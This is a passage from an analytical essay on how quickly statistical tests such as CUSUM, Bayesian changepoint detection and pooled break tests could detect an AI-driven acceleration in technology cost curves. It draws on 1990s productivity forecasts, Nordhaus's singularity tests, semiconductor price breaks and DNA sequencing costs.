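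Both columns assume that the yearly changes are independent. If they are as correlated as Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors suggest, the simple formula gives 39 years for solar modules and 16 for a typical technology, at one false alarm a century. An observer who ignored the correlation and kept the old threshold would get alarms sooner, but false alarms would be roughly two to four times as frequent.

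The observer also needs an accurate estimate of the old drift. An estimate from the 33 yearly changes in the solar series has a standard error of 0.026. If the true drift had been one standard error faster than the estimate all along, at about -0.126, the CUSUM would raise a false alarm every 44 years instead of every 100, and each one would look like an acceleration.

Finally, the analyst has to decide in advance how large an acceleration to look for. A CUSUM set up for a doubling treats any yearly fall below 0.15 as evidence against a break. If AI made solar modules improve 1.44 times as fast, the average fall would be 0.144, and W would drift slightly downward even after the break. An alarm would still come after about 28 years on average, because noise would push W up to the threshold more often than before. Setting up the CUSUM for the smaller change shortens the wait only to about 26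 years. By then, the chance that an alarm would have come without any break is roughly one in four, so the alarm would be weak evidence of a break.

### A running probability of a break

Someone deciding whether to inspect battery laboratories may prefer a probability to a simple alarm. Adams and MacKay (2007) describe a way to calculate one in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*. The method tracks the run length, the number of observations since the last changepoint. Because the run length is uncertain, the method assigns a probability to every possible value and updates all of them when a new figure arrives.

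For a cost series, a yearly update has four steps. First, for each possible run length (the number of years since the last break), the observer uses only the data since that break to calculate how probable the new change was. Second, the observer multiplies this by the run length's old probability and by the chance that no break has just happened, and assigns the result to a run length one year longer. Third, the observer repeats the multiplication using the chance that a break has just happened, adds up the results for all the old run lengths, and assigns the total to a run length of zero. Fourth, the observer scales the probabilities so that they add up to one. After a real acceleration, probability gradually moves from a run length of, say, 30 years to one of three or four.

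The calculation needs a prior break rate, the chance, assumed before seeing the data, that a trend breaks in any given year. In the simplest version this rate is a constant, 1/λ, so breaks come every λ years on average. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) treats λ as a setting that makes detection more sensitive when it is smaller.

Suppose that the annual drift in the log cost of solar modules can only be -0.10 or -0.20, that the observer starts out sure it is still -0.10, and that log cost then falls by exactly 0.20 every year. Each year's fall is 1.25 times as probable under the faster drift as under the slower one.

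| Prior break rate | Probability of a break after 5 years | After 10 years | First year above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10 years | 60% | 90% | 5 |
| One in 50 years | 18% | 49% | 11 |
| One in 100 years | 10% | 31% | 14 |

All three observers see the same prices, but after five years one thinks a break has probably happened, while another puts the chance at one in ten. Adams and MacKay's own examples had far more data to outweigh the prior. They used 4,050 measurements from drilling a well, three years of daily stock returns, and weekly counts of coal mining disasters over more than a century. In a cost series with 15 or 30 yearly values, the prior largely determines the result for a long time. The full method takes even longer to detect a break than this table shows, because it also has to estimate the new drift from the few observations since the break.

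An observer who expects AI to transform research could reasonably choose a high break rate from 2025 onward. The method would then flag breaks sooner, but partly because the observer assumed they were coming, and someone who doubts that AI matters would have no reason to accept the result. Reporting the probability under several break rates, as in the table, at least makes the assumption visible. It would be less arbitrary to use the rate at which cost trends broke before AI could have been the cause. A single series of 15 or 30 years is too short to estimate that rate, so the estimate must draw on many technologies.

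## Pooling many technologies, and what aggregate statistics showed

Fifty 15-year cost series together contain 750 years of data. If their trends had broken 15 times in all, the break rate would be about one per 50 years of data, with a plausible range from one per 30 to one per 90.

Pooling should also make a new break easier to detect. AI that is useful in many kinds of research would steepen many cost curves at about the same time, whereas most noise affects only one technology. A shortage of refined silicon, for example, raises the cost of solar modules but not of lithium batteries. Averaging over many technologies keeps the shared change and cancels much of the noise.

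### How much averaging helps

Take N technologies that all have volatility K, and suppose that AI changes every drift by δ in the same year. If their shocks are independent of each other, the average of the N yearly changes has a standard deviation of K/√N. The delay for a known break date then shrinks to

n = (2.49·K/δ)²/N

so ten technologies need a tenth of the time that one does.

Real shocks are partly shared, because a recession or a jump in energy prices affects many products at once. If the average correlation between two series is ρ, the variance of the pooled change is K²·(1 + (N - 1)ρ)/N, and the N series are worth only

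N/(1 + (N - 1)ρ)

independent ones.

| Number of series | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.5 | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| 500 | 500 | 19.3 | 9.8 | 3.3 |
| No limit | No limit | 20 | 10 | 3.3 |

The effective number of independent series can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of ρ = 0.1, the first 50 series are equivalent to about 8.5 independent ones, and another 450 add only about 1.3 more. An observer would learn more from a few technologies with unrelated supply chains than from a long list of similar products. Farmer and Lafond's collection is weak in this respect because its many chemicals and metals share fuels and raw materials.

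Even so, 8.5 is a large improvement. The next table applies it to the typical technology from the earlier delay calculations, with a drift of -0.10, a volatility of 0.096 and shocks that carry over from year to year.

| Progress becomes | One technology, old trend known | Pool of 50, old trend known | Pool of 50, 14 years of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 120 years | 14 years | Never |
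| 1.44 times as fast | 56 years | 7 years | 13 years |
| 2 times as fast | 11 years | 1.3 years | 1.4 years |

("Never" means that the test never reaches 80% power.)

These figures assume that every technology responds by the same proportion. If only a third respond, the average change is a third as large and the delay is nine times as long, which cancels the whole benefit of pooling 50 series. An observer who knew which technologies had responded would do slightly better by tracking just one of them. Research also takes far longer to affect drug prices than software prices, so the responses would be staggered and the average would bend slowly.

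The series should be weighted unequally because they supply different amounts of evidence. If AI multiplies every drift by the same factor, the evidence a series supplies each year is proportional to (drift/volatility)². This squared ratio is 4.3 for transistors, 0.44 for solar modules and 0.08 for primary aluminum, so one transistor series supplies as much evidence each year as about ten solar series or 57 aluminum ones. A pool with the statistically best weights could therefore be mostly a chip index. It would raise an alarm sooner, but the alarm would be little evidence of an acceleration in batteries or drugs. Recalculating the result without the chips would be a sensible precaution.

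### A common break, or fifty separate tests

An average can show that costs are falling faster, but it is worse at showing when this began. In 2010, the economist Jushan Bai proposed a method for estimating the date. For every possible break date, the analyst fits one drift before the date and another after it to each series separately, then adds up the squared deviations across all the series. The estimated break is the date with the smallest total. In a single series, a lucky run can easily make the wrong year fit best. Pooling reduces this risk because a common break improves the fit of all the series in the same year, while lucky runs in different technologies fall in different years.

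Bai proved that, as the number of series grows, the estimated break year converges to the true one, even if only one observation comes after the break. Adding more years to a single series can't achieve this. This matters for attributing a break to AI because a date known to within one year is much stronger evidence than one known to within eight.

The method has drawbacks as a detector of AI's influence. It assumes that a break occurred and estimates only its date, so a separate test has to establish that there was one. It also uses squared deviations, which don't show the direction of a change. If half of the technologies sped up and the other half slowed down, the break would look as clear as if all of them had sped up. Finally, the basic result assumes that shocks to different series are unrelated. A recession that pushed down every price in one year could be mistaken for a common break.

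Technologies can also be tested individually, instead of pooled, to see which ones have changed. With 50 series and a 5% false alarm rate for each test, this produces 2.5 false alarms on average and a 92% chance of at least one. The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the 50 tests, so each has to pass at the 0.1% level. This raises the threshold from 1.645 standard errors to 3.09 and multiplies the detection delay by 2.5. For the typical technology, detecting a doubling would take 27 years instead of 11.

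A milder remedy limits the share of false alarms among the flagged technologies instead of trying to avoid every false alarm. The analyst ranks the technologies by strength of evidence and flags the first k if the kth has a p-value below 0.05·k/50. For example, the analyst can flag ten technologies if the tenth has a p-value below 0.01.

The number of alarms can also be evidence of a general acceleration. If nothing has changed and the series are independent, there is about a 4% chance that six or more of the 50 tests will give false alarms. With a correlation of 0.1 between the series, that chance rises to about 10%, because false alarms tend to cluster. An observer who ignores this correlation would find a general acceleration too often.

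### How long forecasters took to notice the 1990s

The best real-world test of pooling comes from US labor productivity, or output per hour worked. It grew by about 3% a year from 1948 to 1973, by 1.5% until 1995, and by about 3% again for a decade or so. Productivity for the whole economy pools progress from every industry, but it is still very noisy. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) puts the standard deviation of yearly growth at about the size of the shifts. Setting K equal to δ in the formula for a known break date gives a delay of about six years.

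Professional forecasters did roughly that well. Edge and her colleagues collected the long-run forecasts that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the president's Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) and the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) published early each year.

| Forecast made in | CBO | CEA | SPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 1997 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 1998 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
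| 1999 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 2001 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2.5% |

Two years into the acceleration, none of the three forecasts was higher than at the start. Most of the adjustment came in 2000. Forecasters had taken about as long to recognize the slowdown of the 1970s. The CEA assumed growth of 2.8% in 1970, 2.4% in 1974 and 2.1% in 1977, and didn't lower its assumption to 1.5% until 1979.

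A one-line rule reproduces this behavior closely:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115·(this year's growth - old estimate)

The rule is a simple Kalman filter, a standard way of tracking a quantity hidden by noise. The weight of 0.115 reflects how rarely the trend shifts compared with how much growth varies from year to year. After a lasting change, the rule takes almost six years to close half the gap between its estimate and the new trend. The forecasters had reason to adjust slowly, because with data this noisy, a faster rule would have followed many changes that soon reversed.

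The early data were also wrong. Anderson and Kliesen (2005), in *Productivity Measurement and Monetary Policymaking During the 1990s*, report that the productivity figures published during 1995 and 1996 showed no faster growth, whereas revised data show that the acceleration had begun even before 1995. Analysts eventually traced much of it to a faster fall in chip prices, so the aggregate data reflected a change in one cost curve late and in diluted form.

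### What Kahn and Rich gained by combining series

James Kahn and Robert Rich, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked whether other data would have revealed the change sooner. According to the standard theory of economic growth, faster technical progress eventually raises output per hour, real pay per hour and consumer spending per hour worked at the same rate. The three series have different short-run noise but share a trend. Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, used this to estimate the trend from all three at once. In simplified form, each series i follows

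Q_i(t) = γ·X(t) + λ_i·x(t) + z_i(t)

X is the shared trend, x is the business cycle and z_i is noise specific to series i. Detrended hours worked are a fourth series, which helps to identify the cycle. The trend can grow at one of two rates, 2.9% and 1.3% a year in a later version of the model, and has a small chance of switching between them each quarter. The model calculates the probability that the economy is in the fast regime.

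With productivity and hours alone, that probability ended near 0.5 in 2002, after six years of faster growth. With pay and consumption added, it reached 0.69 on data through the end of 1998 and passed 0.9 one quarter later. Adding either pay or consumption made a big difference, and adding the other as well helped only modestly, which is roughly what one would expect from the formula for correlated series.

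That exercise used revised figures, which nobody had in 1998. In *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (2006), Kahn and Rich therefore assembled the data as they stood each August from 1993 onward, except 1996, when a change in price indexes left a gap. The August 1997 data showed no change in the long-run outlook. The 1998 data distinctly raised the probability of fast growth, and by 1999 the results nearly matched those calculated with hindsight. Kahn and Rich conclude that the model would have given a first sign of the change within a year and conclusive evidence within two.

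The two-year delay is counted from 1997, the model's own date for the switch. Counting from 1995, when revised data already showed faster growth, the delay was about four years. The model's probability of a switch was close to 1 by August 1999, only about half a year before the forecasters' big revision, though its first sign of the switch came a year and a half before that revision. Kahn and Rich designed the model when they already knew about the acceleration. Both of its growth rates had occurred before, and neither would fit an economy in which AI raised trend growth to 5%.

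The gain in speed came with more false alarms. In the 2003 exercise, the combined model put the probability of a return to fast growth at 0.72 in 1977, 0.82 in 1986 and 0.67 in 1992, but all three estimates fell to 0.10 or less once later data were included. The model using productivity alone gave fewer false alarms. However, the combined model forecast growth better one and four quarters ahead, which suggests that it wasn't just fitting noise.

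Another warning came in the third quarter of 2005, when real pay seemed to be growing slowly and the model's estimated risk of a return to slow growth began to rise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then revised pay upward. By November 2006 the probability of slow growth was below 0.05, and Kahn and Rich called the episode a false alarm. They may have been too quick to do so, because the Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* dates the productivity revival to 1997–2005. If the revival did end in 2005, the revised data removed a correct warning just when it was needed.

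Combining series offers little protection against an error they share. All three series in the model are divided by hours worked, so an error in hours shifts them all together, and Kahn and Rich note that a faulty price index could do the same. Adding more data doesn't always help, either. When they added stock prices, which might be expected to respond first to good news about technology, the model's assessments became more erratic, even with hindsight.

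The trial supports a somewhat different kind of pooling from averaging 50 technologies. Kahn and Rich combined several measures of one trend, which they had theoretical reasons to expect would move together. For solar modules, the closest equivalent would be to track price, cell efficiency and silicon used per watt together.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looks in aggregate statistics for a much larger change. He models an economy that produces output from labor and information capital, such as computers and software, which improves very quickly. The outcome depends on how easily information capital can replace labor. If the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, labor remains the bottleneck and better computers eventually stop mattering for growth. If it is above 1, capital takes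 over a growing share of production, and growth accelerates without limit. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth explodes after about 70 years.

Nordhaus derived six signs of such a path, added a seventh from consumer demand, and checked them against US data that mostly end between 2012 and 2014.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data showed | Result |
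|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on goods that get cheaper quickly | The share fell slightly | Negative |
| Productivity growth accelerates | Slight downward trend since 1949 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods prices fall faster and faster relative to wages | The fall slowed | Negative |
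| The ratio of capital to output rises rapidly | It fell slightly | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Intellectual property went from 2.8% to 6.4% between 1960 and 2012 | Positive |
| Wage growth accelerates | It slowed after 2000 | Negative |

He extrapolated the two positive trends and estimated that the singularity, which he defined as economic growth above 20% a year, was about a century or more away.

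The test of capital goods prices comes closest to a pooled cost curve. The price of all private capital goods fell relative to wages by 1.4% a year from 1960 to 1990, by 1.5% in the 1990s and by 0.5% from 2000 to 2012. Nearly all of the apparent slowdown reflects slower growth in real wages, which dropped from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% afterward. The index also includes houses and office buildings, which make up a large part of the capital stock and would hide a faster fall in the price of machines.

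A more basic problem with using the tests as an early warning is that they measure whether machines are replacing labor across the economy, so research could speed up considerably before they showed anything. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, points out that growth in Nordhaus's model accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. Extrapolating a past trend in capital's share also assumes that the trend won't steepen, but an early warning would need to detect that steepening.

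Aggregates also weight each product by how much people spend on it. Nordhaus puts computers at about 2% of consumption in 2000, with prices falling about 10% a year relative to other goods. If prices had fallen twice as fast, total growth would have risen by only 0.2 percentage points. Given the postwar volatility of productivity, a test would need about 350 years of data to detect such a change. A test on computer prices would detect it in a small fraction of that time.

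Official statistics may miss some progress. Nordhaus calculates that if they understate productivity growth in consumers' information technology by 10% a year, they understate total growth by 0.025 percentage points a year. But these products make up about 2.5% of the economy, so the error would be 0.25 percentage points. This is still too small to hide a singularity, but it isn't trivial next to average productivity growth of 1.3%.

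### Productivity in 2026

US productivity is growing faster again. It rose at an annualized rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures published on November 5 (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). The increase over the whole year was 2.1% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). The Productivity Institute put the trend at 2.5% in the first quarter, the strongest since the revival that ended in 2005.

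The figures are still subject to revision. The first estimate of economic growth for July to September was 3.4% (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*), and four weeks later it was raised to 4.3% (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its productivity figure between the two estimates, so it will probably have to raise that figure. In March the bureau had already cut its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which raised average productivity growth over the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%. A revision like that would also have raised all three of Kahn and Rich's series at once.

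The current model most similar to theirs is in the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026). It also switches between fast and slow regimes, but uses one measure at a time. With data to the end of 2025, it gives a 57% probability of fast growth based on labor productivity, but only 21% based on total factor productivity, which measures output relative to both capital and labor. The gap suggests that workers have been producing more partly because companies bought them more equipment, so the lower figure is more relevant as evidence of faster technical progress.

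The San Francisco Fed also ran the model on data ending in 1997. The result was about as inconclusive then, and labor productivity again gave the stronger signal. The bank takes this as grounds for cautious optimism, but it shows only that a real acceleration can look like this at an early stage. Kahn and Rich's false alarms of 1977, 1986 and 1992 show that similar signals can also appear without one. If the trend did rise by one percentage point around the end of 2022, a test with a known break date would confirm it around 2030 at the earliest. The test would need about seven years at the lower volatility of productivity that Kahn and Rich measured after 1996, or about 14 at the postwar volatility.

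Industry data offer a more direct check on whether AI is the cause, since a general-purpose technology should raise productivity in many industries. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) found in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* that a small set of industries accounts for most of the gains since late 2022. Productivity has tended to grow faster in industries that use more AI, but AI adoption explains little of the overall acceleration.

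## Computing and the chip price break of 1995

Chip prices began to fall much faster around 1995, and chips accounted for much of the faster productivity growth of the late 1990s. This is the best-documented past case for testing a detector, because economists have since tested the price series for breaks and compared the results with engineering records. Computing also has the longest cost record of any fast-improving technology, which gives reason to doubt that costs fall at one average rate until something disturbs them.

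### Two centuries of computing costs

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) gathers prices and speeds for 253 calculating devices, from nineteenth-century mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006. Nordhaus measures computing power relative to a person with pencil and paper, who needs about seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers. Computing that cost $458 by hand, in 2006 dollars, still cost $92 on a typical machine of 1900–1939. By 2006 the cost of the same computing had fallen about seven-trillion-fold, nearly all of it after electronic machines replaced mechanical ones. The table converts his logarithmic rates into percentages.

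| Period | Yearly fall in the cost of computing |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% |
| 1945–1955 | 36% |
| 1955–1965 | 35% |
| 1965–1975 | 30% |
| 1975–1985 | 19% |
| 1985–1995 | 52% |
| 1995–2006 | 46% |

Only the accelerations of 1945 and 1985 were statistically significant. Nordhaus's results don't show the chip price break of 1995. He allowed the slope to change only once every ten years, so the second acceleration could have begun some years before or after 1985. He also fitted lines to the logarithm of cost itself, which can make a random walk appear to change slope. But noise can't explain a jump from under 1% a year to 36%. The computer scientist Jim Gray had reported a similar pattern in *What Next?* (1999). In his chart, the computing power a dollar buys doubled every seven years at first, every 2.3 years from about 1955, and every year from 1985.

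Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested whether the rate of progress was constant. They took six measures of progress in storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century, and kept only the machines that set a record. They could reject a constant rate for all six. Two straight lines on a logarithmic chart, joined at a break, fitted better, as did a smooth curve on which the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year. If the doubling time starts at ten years and shrinks by a month a year, it reaches five years after 60 years and zero after 120. Since performance can't become infinite, such a curve must eventually stop fitting the data.

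The data couldn't show whether the record consisted of two straight lines or followed the smooth curve, and this affects how to detect an acceleration. A steeper fall indicates a real change if the record is two straight lines, but on the smooth curve costs were going to fall faster anyway. In that case, a test that assumes a constant drift will eventually raise a false alarm.

Since 2005 the cost of computing has fallen more slowly. Coyle and Hampton measured the cost of computing on general-purpose processors with four performance tests. On average it fell by about 36% a year in 2000–2005, 19% in 2005–2015 and 3% in 2015–2022. Graphics chips, which suit machine learning better, still got about 17% cheaper a year in 2015–2022. An observer who tracked only general-purpose processors would have seen progress almost stop while many users were moving to graphics chips.

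A constant drift is therefore a fair assumption for computing over a decade or two, but not over a century. The decline in costs sped up in 1945 and 1985 and slowed down in 2005 and 2015, and AI research tools played no part in either acceleration. A detector for computing costs should take its baseline from recent decades, and an alarm is weaker evidence of AI's influence in computing than in a technology whose pace had never changed.

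### Three price series and their breaks

*Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress* (Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel, 2006) examines three quality-adjusted price series that end in 2004. One is a yearly index for all integrated circuits that starts in 1975. The other two are quarterly and cover memory chips (DRAM) from 1975 and microprocessors from 1987.

| Yearly fall in price | Before 1994 | 1994–2001 | 2001–2004 |
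|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors | 30.0% (from 1988) | 63.1% | 40.5% |
| Memory chips | 28.4% (from 1975) | 48.3% | 11.1% |
| All integrated circuits | 22.5% (from 1975) | 47.1% | 28.2% |

For microprocessors, the drift went from -0.36 to -1.00, so the logarithm of price fell 2.8 times as fast as before.

Aizcorbe and colleagues couldn't rule out a unit root in any of the series, so they tested the changes in log price for breaks, using Bai and Perron's procedure and allowing at most two. In the next table, a first break is significant at the 5% level if the statistic exceeds 8.0 and at the 10% level if it exceeds 6.6. For a second break, the thresholds are 10.1 and 8.5.

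| Series | Statistic for any break | Date of first break | Statistic for a second break | Date of second break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors | 40.3 | Spring 1994 | 15.8 | Late 2001 |
| Memory chips | 8.6 | Late 1995 | 9.4 | Late 2001 |
| All integrated circuits | 7.4 | 1995 | 7.3 | None |

The first break in microprocessor prices is unmistakable. The index of all integrated circuits shows a break only at the 10% level, even though microprocessors accounted for about three-quarters of its decline from 1992 to 2004. The index has just 30 yearly values, and prices of the other chips in it followed their own markets. Pooling weakened the evidence here by diluting the break in microprocessor prices.

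Memory prices are harder to interpret because they swing with gluts and shortages. They dropped from late 1995 to mid-1998, after manufacturers had added a lot of capacity, and then hardly moved until late 2000. Farmer and Lafond estimated a volatility of 0.38 for DRAM. At that level, even if the date of the break were known, a test would need about eight years to detect a change of this size reliably, and the fast period lasted only six years.

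### Markup, cost and quality

A price can fall faster because the seller earns less, because production gets cheaper or because the product improves. Aizcorbe and colleagues separated these causes with an identity:

quality-adjusted price = (price/cost) × (cost/transistor) ÷ other quality

The markup is the ratio of price to cost. "Other quality" is everything buyers value in a chip besides its number of transistors. Nobody measures it directly, so it is whatever remains after subtracting the other terms, and it includes any errors in them.

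The markup comes from company accounts, Intel's for microprocessors and Micron's for memory. If operating profit is a share s of sales, the markup is 1/(1 - s). If operating profit falls from 40% of sales to 30%, the markup falls from 1.67 to 1.43, or by 14%.

Aizcorbe and colleagues report the parts as yearly percentages. The table below restates them as changes in drift, which add up apart from rounding. A negative number means the item made prices fall faster than before.

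| Break | Change in drift | From markup | From cost per transistor | From other quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips, 1995 | -0.61 | -0.29 | -0.32 | 0.00 |
| Memory chips, 2001 | +0.65 | +0.26 | +0.31 | +0.08 |
| Microprocessors, 1994 | -0.64 | -0.08 | -0.04 | -0.52 |
| Microprocessors, 2001 | +0.48 | +0.16 | +0.13 | +0.19 |

Almost half of the acceleration in the decline of memory prices came from changes in the markup. Micron's markup rose by 14.5% a year from 1990 to 1995, which held prices up while costs were falling, and then shrank by 14.7% a year until 2001. A detector based on prices would have registered this turn in the business cycle as technological progress.

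In microprocessors, the markup mattered much less. Cost per transistor fell by 32% a year before the break and 35% a year after it. About four-fifths of the acceleration came from other gains in measured quality. Aizcorbe and colleagues point to design improvements such as cache memory, which stores frequently used data for quick access, and faster connections between the processor and the rest of the computer. They also think buyers became willing to pay more for speed as the internet spread. That would raise measured quality without any improvement in the chips, and the data can't separate the two effects.

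An earlier study, *Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?* (Aizcorbe 2005), also pointed to quality. It used different cost data, industry estimates of what each Intel chip cost to manufacture. The price index fell by 17% a quarter in 1993–1995 and by 29% a quarter in 1996–1999. Shrinking markups contributed 5.8 percentage points a quarter in both periods, so they explain part of the fall but none of the acceleration.

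However, the study attributes any fall in the index that doesn't show up in the average chip price to better quality. If competition forced Intel to cut the prices of its old chips sooner, while new ones still entered at the usual high price, the average would hardly move over the years, and the study would count the extra price cuts as better quality.

### Whether the technology sped up

Company accounts can't show whether engineers were making faster progress, because costs also depend on how many chips a factory makes and on the mix of cheap and expensive models. Aizcorbe and colleagues therefore looked at the technology cycle, the time it takes to shrink the smallest feature on a chip by 30%. That feature shrank from 10,000 nanometers in 1969 to 600 in 1993, which is almost eight steps in 24 years, or about three years per step. It then reached 65 nanometers in 2005, a little over six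 steps in 12 years, or just under two years per step.

So the technology did speed up in the 1990s, by a factor of about 1.5. An estimate based on microprocessor prices alone would have been 2.8.

Chip technology didn't slow in 2001, when price declines did. Chipmakers went from 130 to 65 nanometers between 2001 and 2005, still two years per step. Intel's own figures show the production cost per transistor of its leading chips falling by a fairly steady 35% a year from 1995 to 2005. The fault that Byrne and colleagues found in the producer price index doesn't explain the price slowdown either, because it appeared only after 2004. Aizcorbe and colleagues attribute the slowdown to recovering markups, the scale of production and the mix of products, but can't say how much each contributed. If they start the slow period in 2000 instead of 2001, most of the change in Intel's markup disappears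 and cost becomes the main factor.

The evidence for a break in microprocessor prices was significant in both 1994 and 2001. A test based on prices would have indicated the right direction of technical progress in 1994 but, by this measure, the wrong one in 2001.

### Jorgenson, Flamm and Pillai

In 2001 the economist Dale Jorgenson gave the simplest explanation of the faster price falls: technology cycles had shortened from three years to two. Flamm (2004), in *Moore’s Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, checked whether the shorter cycle was enough to explain them. Each new generation of equipment halves the area of a transistor. If the cost of processing a given area of silicon stays constant, the cost of a transistor also halves, which over a three-year cycle is a fall of 21% a year. Memory chip designers did better by building cells in three dimensions, which cut the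 cost to about 0.35 of its previous level with each generation, or 30% a year. That rate matches the price record from 1974 to 1995.

With the same ingenuity and a two-year cycle, cost falls by 41% a year, to √0.35, or 0.59, of its previous level. But prices of both memory chips and microprocessors fell by more than 60% a year in the late 1990s. Flamm concluded that much of the difference had to be temporary, and suggested swings in demand, fiercer competition and shorter product lives as likely causes. He expected price declines to settle above 40% a year. Microprocessor prices fell by 40.5% a year in 2001–2004, but memory prices fell by only 11% a year.

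His figures also show that the size of a break depends heavily on the baseline, so a short record can exaggerate it. Memory prices fell by 64% a year from late 1995 to late 1998. Measured by drift, that is eight times as fast as in 1991–1995, when strong demand for personal computers held prices up, but only twice as fast as in 1975–1985.

After decades of three-year steps, chip research moved to two-year steps because people organized it differently. Sematech, a research consortium of American chip makers, set out in 1992 to bring in new technology sooner. The industry also began to publish a shared roadmap so that the suppliers of dozens of separate technologies could aim for the same dates. Korean and Taiwanese competitors added pressure. Flamm doubts that anyone can determine how much the coordination contributed.

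Pillai (2013), in *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, avoids the problem of markups by measuring how fast chips run instead of what they cost. In this model, performance is

m = m₀·T^α/ℓ

where T is the number of transistors on a chip, ℓ is their size and m₀ is a constant. Smaller transistors are faster, and they leave room for more of them. The exponent α measures how well designers turn extra transistors into speed. The most profitable policy is to raise T in proportion to 1/ℓ², so performance grows 1 + 2α times as fast as transistors shrink.

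An industry rule of thumb puts α at about 0.5. By a rough calculation, performance then grows 27% a year with a three-year cycle and 43% with a two-year cycle. Intel's chips actually improved 28% a year in 1971–1989 and 50% a year in 1990–2000, so better equipment from the companies that supply chip makers explains most of the acceleration. From 2001 to 2008, growth dropped to 23% a year although transistors kept shrinking at about the same pace, which would require α to have fallen to about 0.1. After overheating forced designers to use multiple cores, their chips made poorer use of the extra transistors.

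Pillai therefore sees a real slowdown after 2000, where Aizcorbe and colleagues see none. The two accounts are compatible because Aizcorbe and colleagues look at how fast transistors shrank, while Pillai looks at what designers got out of them. The decomposition of microprocessor prices gives Pillai some support. In drift terms, slower growth in other quality accounts for about two-fifths of the 2001 slowdown. The original percentages make this hard to see, because other quality contributes 25.0 points a year before the break and 23.4 after it. But the earlier points came on top of a 38% yearly fall in price per transistor, so they represent a proportionally larger improvement.

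For detecting an AI-driven acceleration, the disagreement is about what "faster research" means. AI could double the pace at which laboratories shrink transistors while chip designers gain little, or it could improve designs while transistors shrink at the same pace as before. Chip prices respond to both kinds of progress and to changes in markups.

### How late the test came

Even with hindsight, nobody can date the acceleration precisely. Its estimated start is around 1985 in Nordhaus's data, around 1990 in Pillai's, 1993 in the equipment record, and 1994 or 1995 in the price tests. The industry's roadmap first dated the shorter cycles to the mid-1990s, but its 2005 edition moved them to 1998, about three years after the price break they were supposed to have caused. If an AI system for chip design had come into use in 1992 or 1996, some of these dates would have supported crediting it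 with the acceleration and others would have ruled it out.

Late data was a bigger obstacle than noise to getting an early warning from microprocessor prices. If the volatility of these prices was about 0.24, as Farmer and Lafond estimated for transistors, a CUSUM designed to detect a doubling would have raised an alarm after about a year. But it would have needed an up-to-date quality-adjusted index, and the one Flamm used for the 1990s comes from a study published in 2000.

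The test that Aizcorbe and colleagues ran would have taken longer. When it checks whether there was any break, it excludes the first and last 25 percent of the record as possible break dates. Someone who repeated it every three months could not have considered a break in spring 1994 until the end of 1996. The memory series starts 12 years earlier, so the excluded periods are longer, and a break in late 1995 could not have been considered until the end of 2002, when the decline in memory prices had already slowed down again.

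Nobody seems to have analyzed the break econometrically for years. Aizcorbe and colleagues believed that their analysis was the first, and that earlier discussions had relied on looking at charts. The first version of their paper dates from July 2003, about nine years after the break in microprocessor prices and well over a year after the fast period had ended. They published the final version in 2008.

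## DNA sequencing and the cost break of 2008

Economists took about nine years to test whether the break in chip prices was statistically significant. By contrast, the cost of DNA sequencing departed from its old trend so abruptly in 2008 that the break is obvious on a chart. This break is therefore an easy test for a detector and a good case for checking what an alarm would have meant.

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) funded large sequencing centers and tracked their costs from 2001 to 2022. In that time the cost of sequencing a human genome fell about 180,000-fold. The yearly rates below are calculated from the cost table in Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand's *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*. The costs in the table are not adjusted for inflation.

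| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Fall | Drift per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 – October 2007 | $95,263,072 | $7,147,571 | 35% a year | -0.43 |
| October 2007 – April 2008 | $7,147,571 | $1,352,982 | 81% in six months | – |
| April 2008 – October 2011 | $1,352,982 | $7,743 | 77% a year | -1.48 |
| October 2011 – April 2015 | $7,743 | $4,211 | 16% a year | -0.17 |
| April 2015 – July 2015 | $4,211 | $1,363 | 68% in three months | – |
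| July 2015 – May 2022 | $1,363 | $525 | 13% a year | -0.14 |

### How the institute counted

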